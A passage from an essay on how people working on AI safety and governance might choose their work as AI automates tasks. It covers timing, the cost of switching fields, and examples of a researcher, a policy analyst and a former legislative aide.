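Someone who discounts only the experiments for automation will rank them last, below the briefs. If they discount all the work by the same rule, coalition-building comes first and the briefs come last. Reasons for doing discounted work anyway also have to apply to every kind of work. If young analysts should write briefs to learn judgement, young researchers should run experiments for the same reason.

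### Timing

The words "in time" in that table matter because the testing bill can prevent a disaster only if it takes effect before a developer releases the model that would cause one. An excellent AI negotiator that arrives a year after that release is no help, so it can be right for people to do a task themselves now even if AI will soon do it better. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Charles Jones, 2026) gives a further reason for urgency. Weak links slow down the benefits of AI, but they may bring the harm forward, because an attacker has to break only one link, such as the security of a virology laboratory.

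The same holds for some research. One comment on the essay about additive and multiplicative research recommends working now on problems that will be hard to speed up with AI, such as policy and very conceptual questions. It recommends the same for problems people need to solve before they can safely use AI for research, including how to supervise it.

Relationships and reputations take years to build, and nobody knows how many years are available. Todd described three possibilities to 80,000 Hours: AI that automates AI research within a couple of years, the same in the early 2030s, or a plateau that might last decades. Acting early has more effect because few people are working on the problem yet. But someone who has spent ten years rising through government may be able to do ten or 100 times as much as a new graduate. If the figure is ten, the graduate's work in a decade will be worth more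 than the same amount of work today, provided the chance that the important decisions are still open then is greater than one in ten. Todd thinks young people should usually plan for somewhat longer than the shortest timeline, while established people can concentrate on the shortest one because they have less to gain from further preparation.

### Fit and the cost of switching

Changing fields uses up part of the time that remains. If a person has $T$ useful years left and needs $c$ of them to become effective in a new field, the new work must be worth more than

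$$\frac{T}{T-c}$$

times as much per year as the old. With two years of retraining and ten years left, it has to be 25% more valuable. With four years left, it has to be twice as valuable. This makes switching for fear of automation least attractive to the people who expect automation soonest, unless they can switch quickly. Todd says people can get into some AI policy jobs in a couple of months, but getting a job is much quicker than earning a senator's trust.

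Retraining can also go to waste. Smith worries that AI could take over a job, then be moved a decade later to more valuable work that needs the computing power, by which time nobody would be training for the original job. An engineer who spent two years becoming a policy analyst might find that AI could now do both jobs.

Todd advises starting from what is valuable now and then adjusting for automation. He would suggest that a student who could become a consultant look for office work that depends more on social skills or management. He wouldn't suggest plumbing, because it still pays much less than consulting and the gap may take a long time to close. Someone in AI safety can likewise often stay in the field and find work that is harder to automate.

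### A researcher, an analyst and a former aide

AI is quickly taking over the work of building and running alignment experiments, but machine-learning researchers who spend most of their week on it have options closer to their current work than lobbying Congress. Africa wants his own team to concentrate on framing precise questions and judging which directions matter, and to build tools that do the execution. He describes this as the team's comparative advantage. A researcher with good judgement can make the same move with almost no retraining, and an experienced one could also become an outside evaluator of AI companies. Lobbying makes sense for the unusual researcher who is already good with people or whom a policymaker already trusts. A junior researcher who only implements other people's ideas has more reason to leave technical research and would lose less by leaving.

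A policy analyst who writes briefs at a think tank would probably do worst by staying in that job, even though it is already in governance and the argument for governance would favor staying. The analyst knows the subject and some of the people, and could move to a committee's staff, an enforcement agency or the part of the think tank that meets officials. There are few of these jobs, but they are similar enough that switching may take months instead of years. An analyst who dislikes meetings might do better building negotiation or auditing tools, where knowing why deals fail is useful and the work doesn't require officials' time.

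The former legislative aide knows people in Congress who return calls, and the other two would need years to build such contacts. The aide would waste them by retraining as a researcher. AI can supply most of the analysis the aide lacks, and in the O-ring model that makes each good conversation more valuable. But the aide should probably use these contacts soon, since they may lose much of their value when a former boss leaves office. They are also most useful to a campaign that doesn't already have someone with the same contacts, and the trade association can hire a former aide too.
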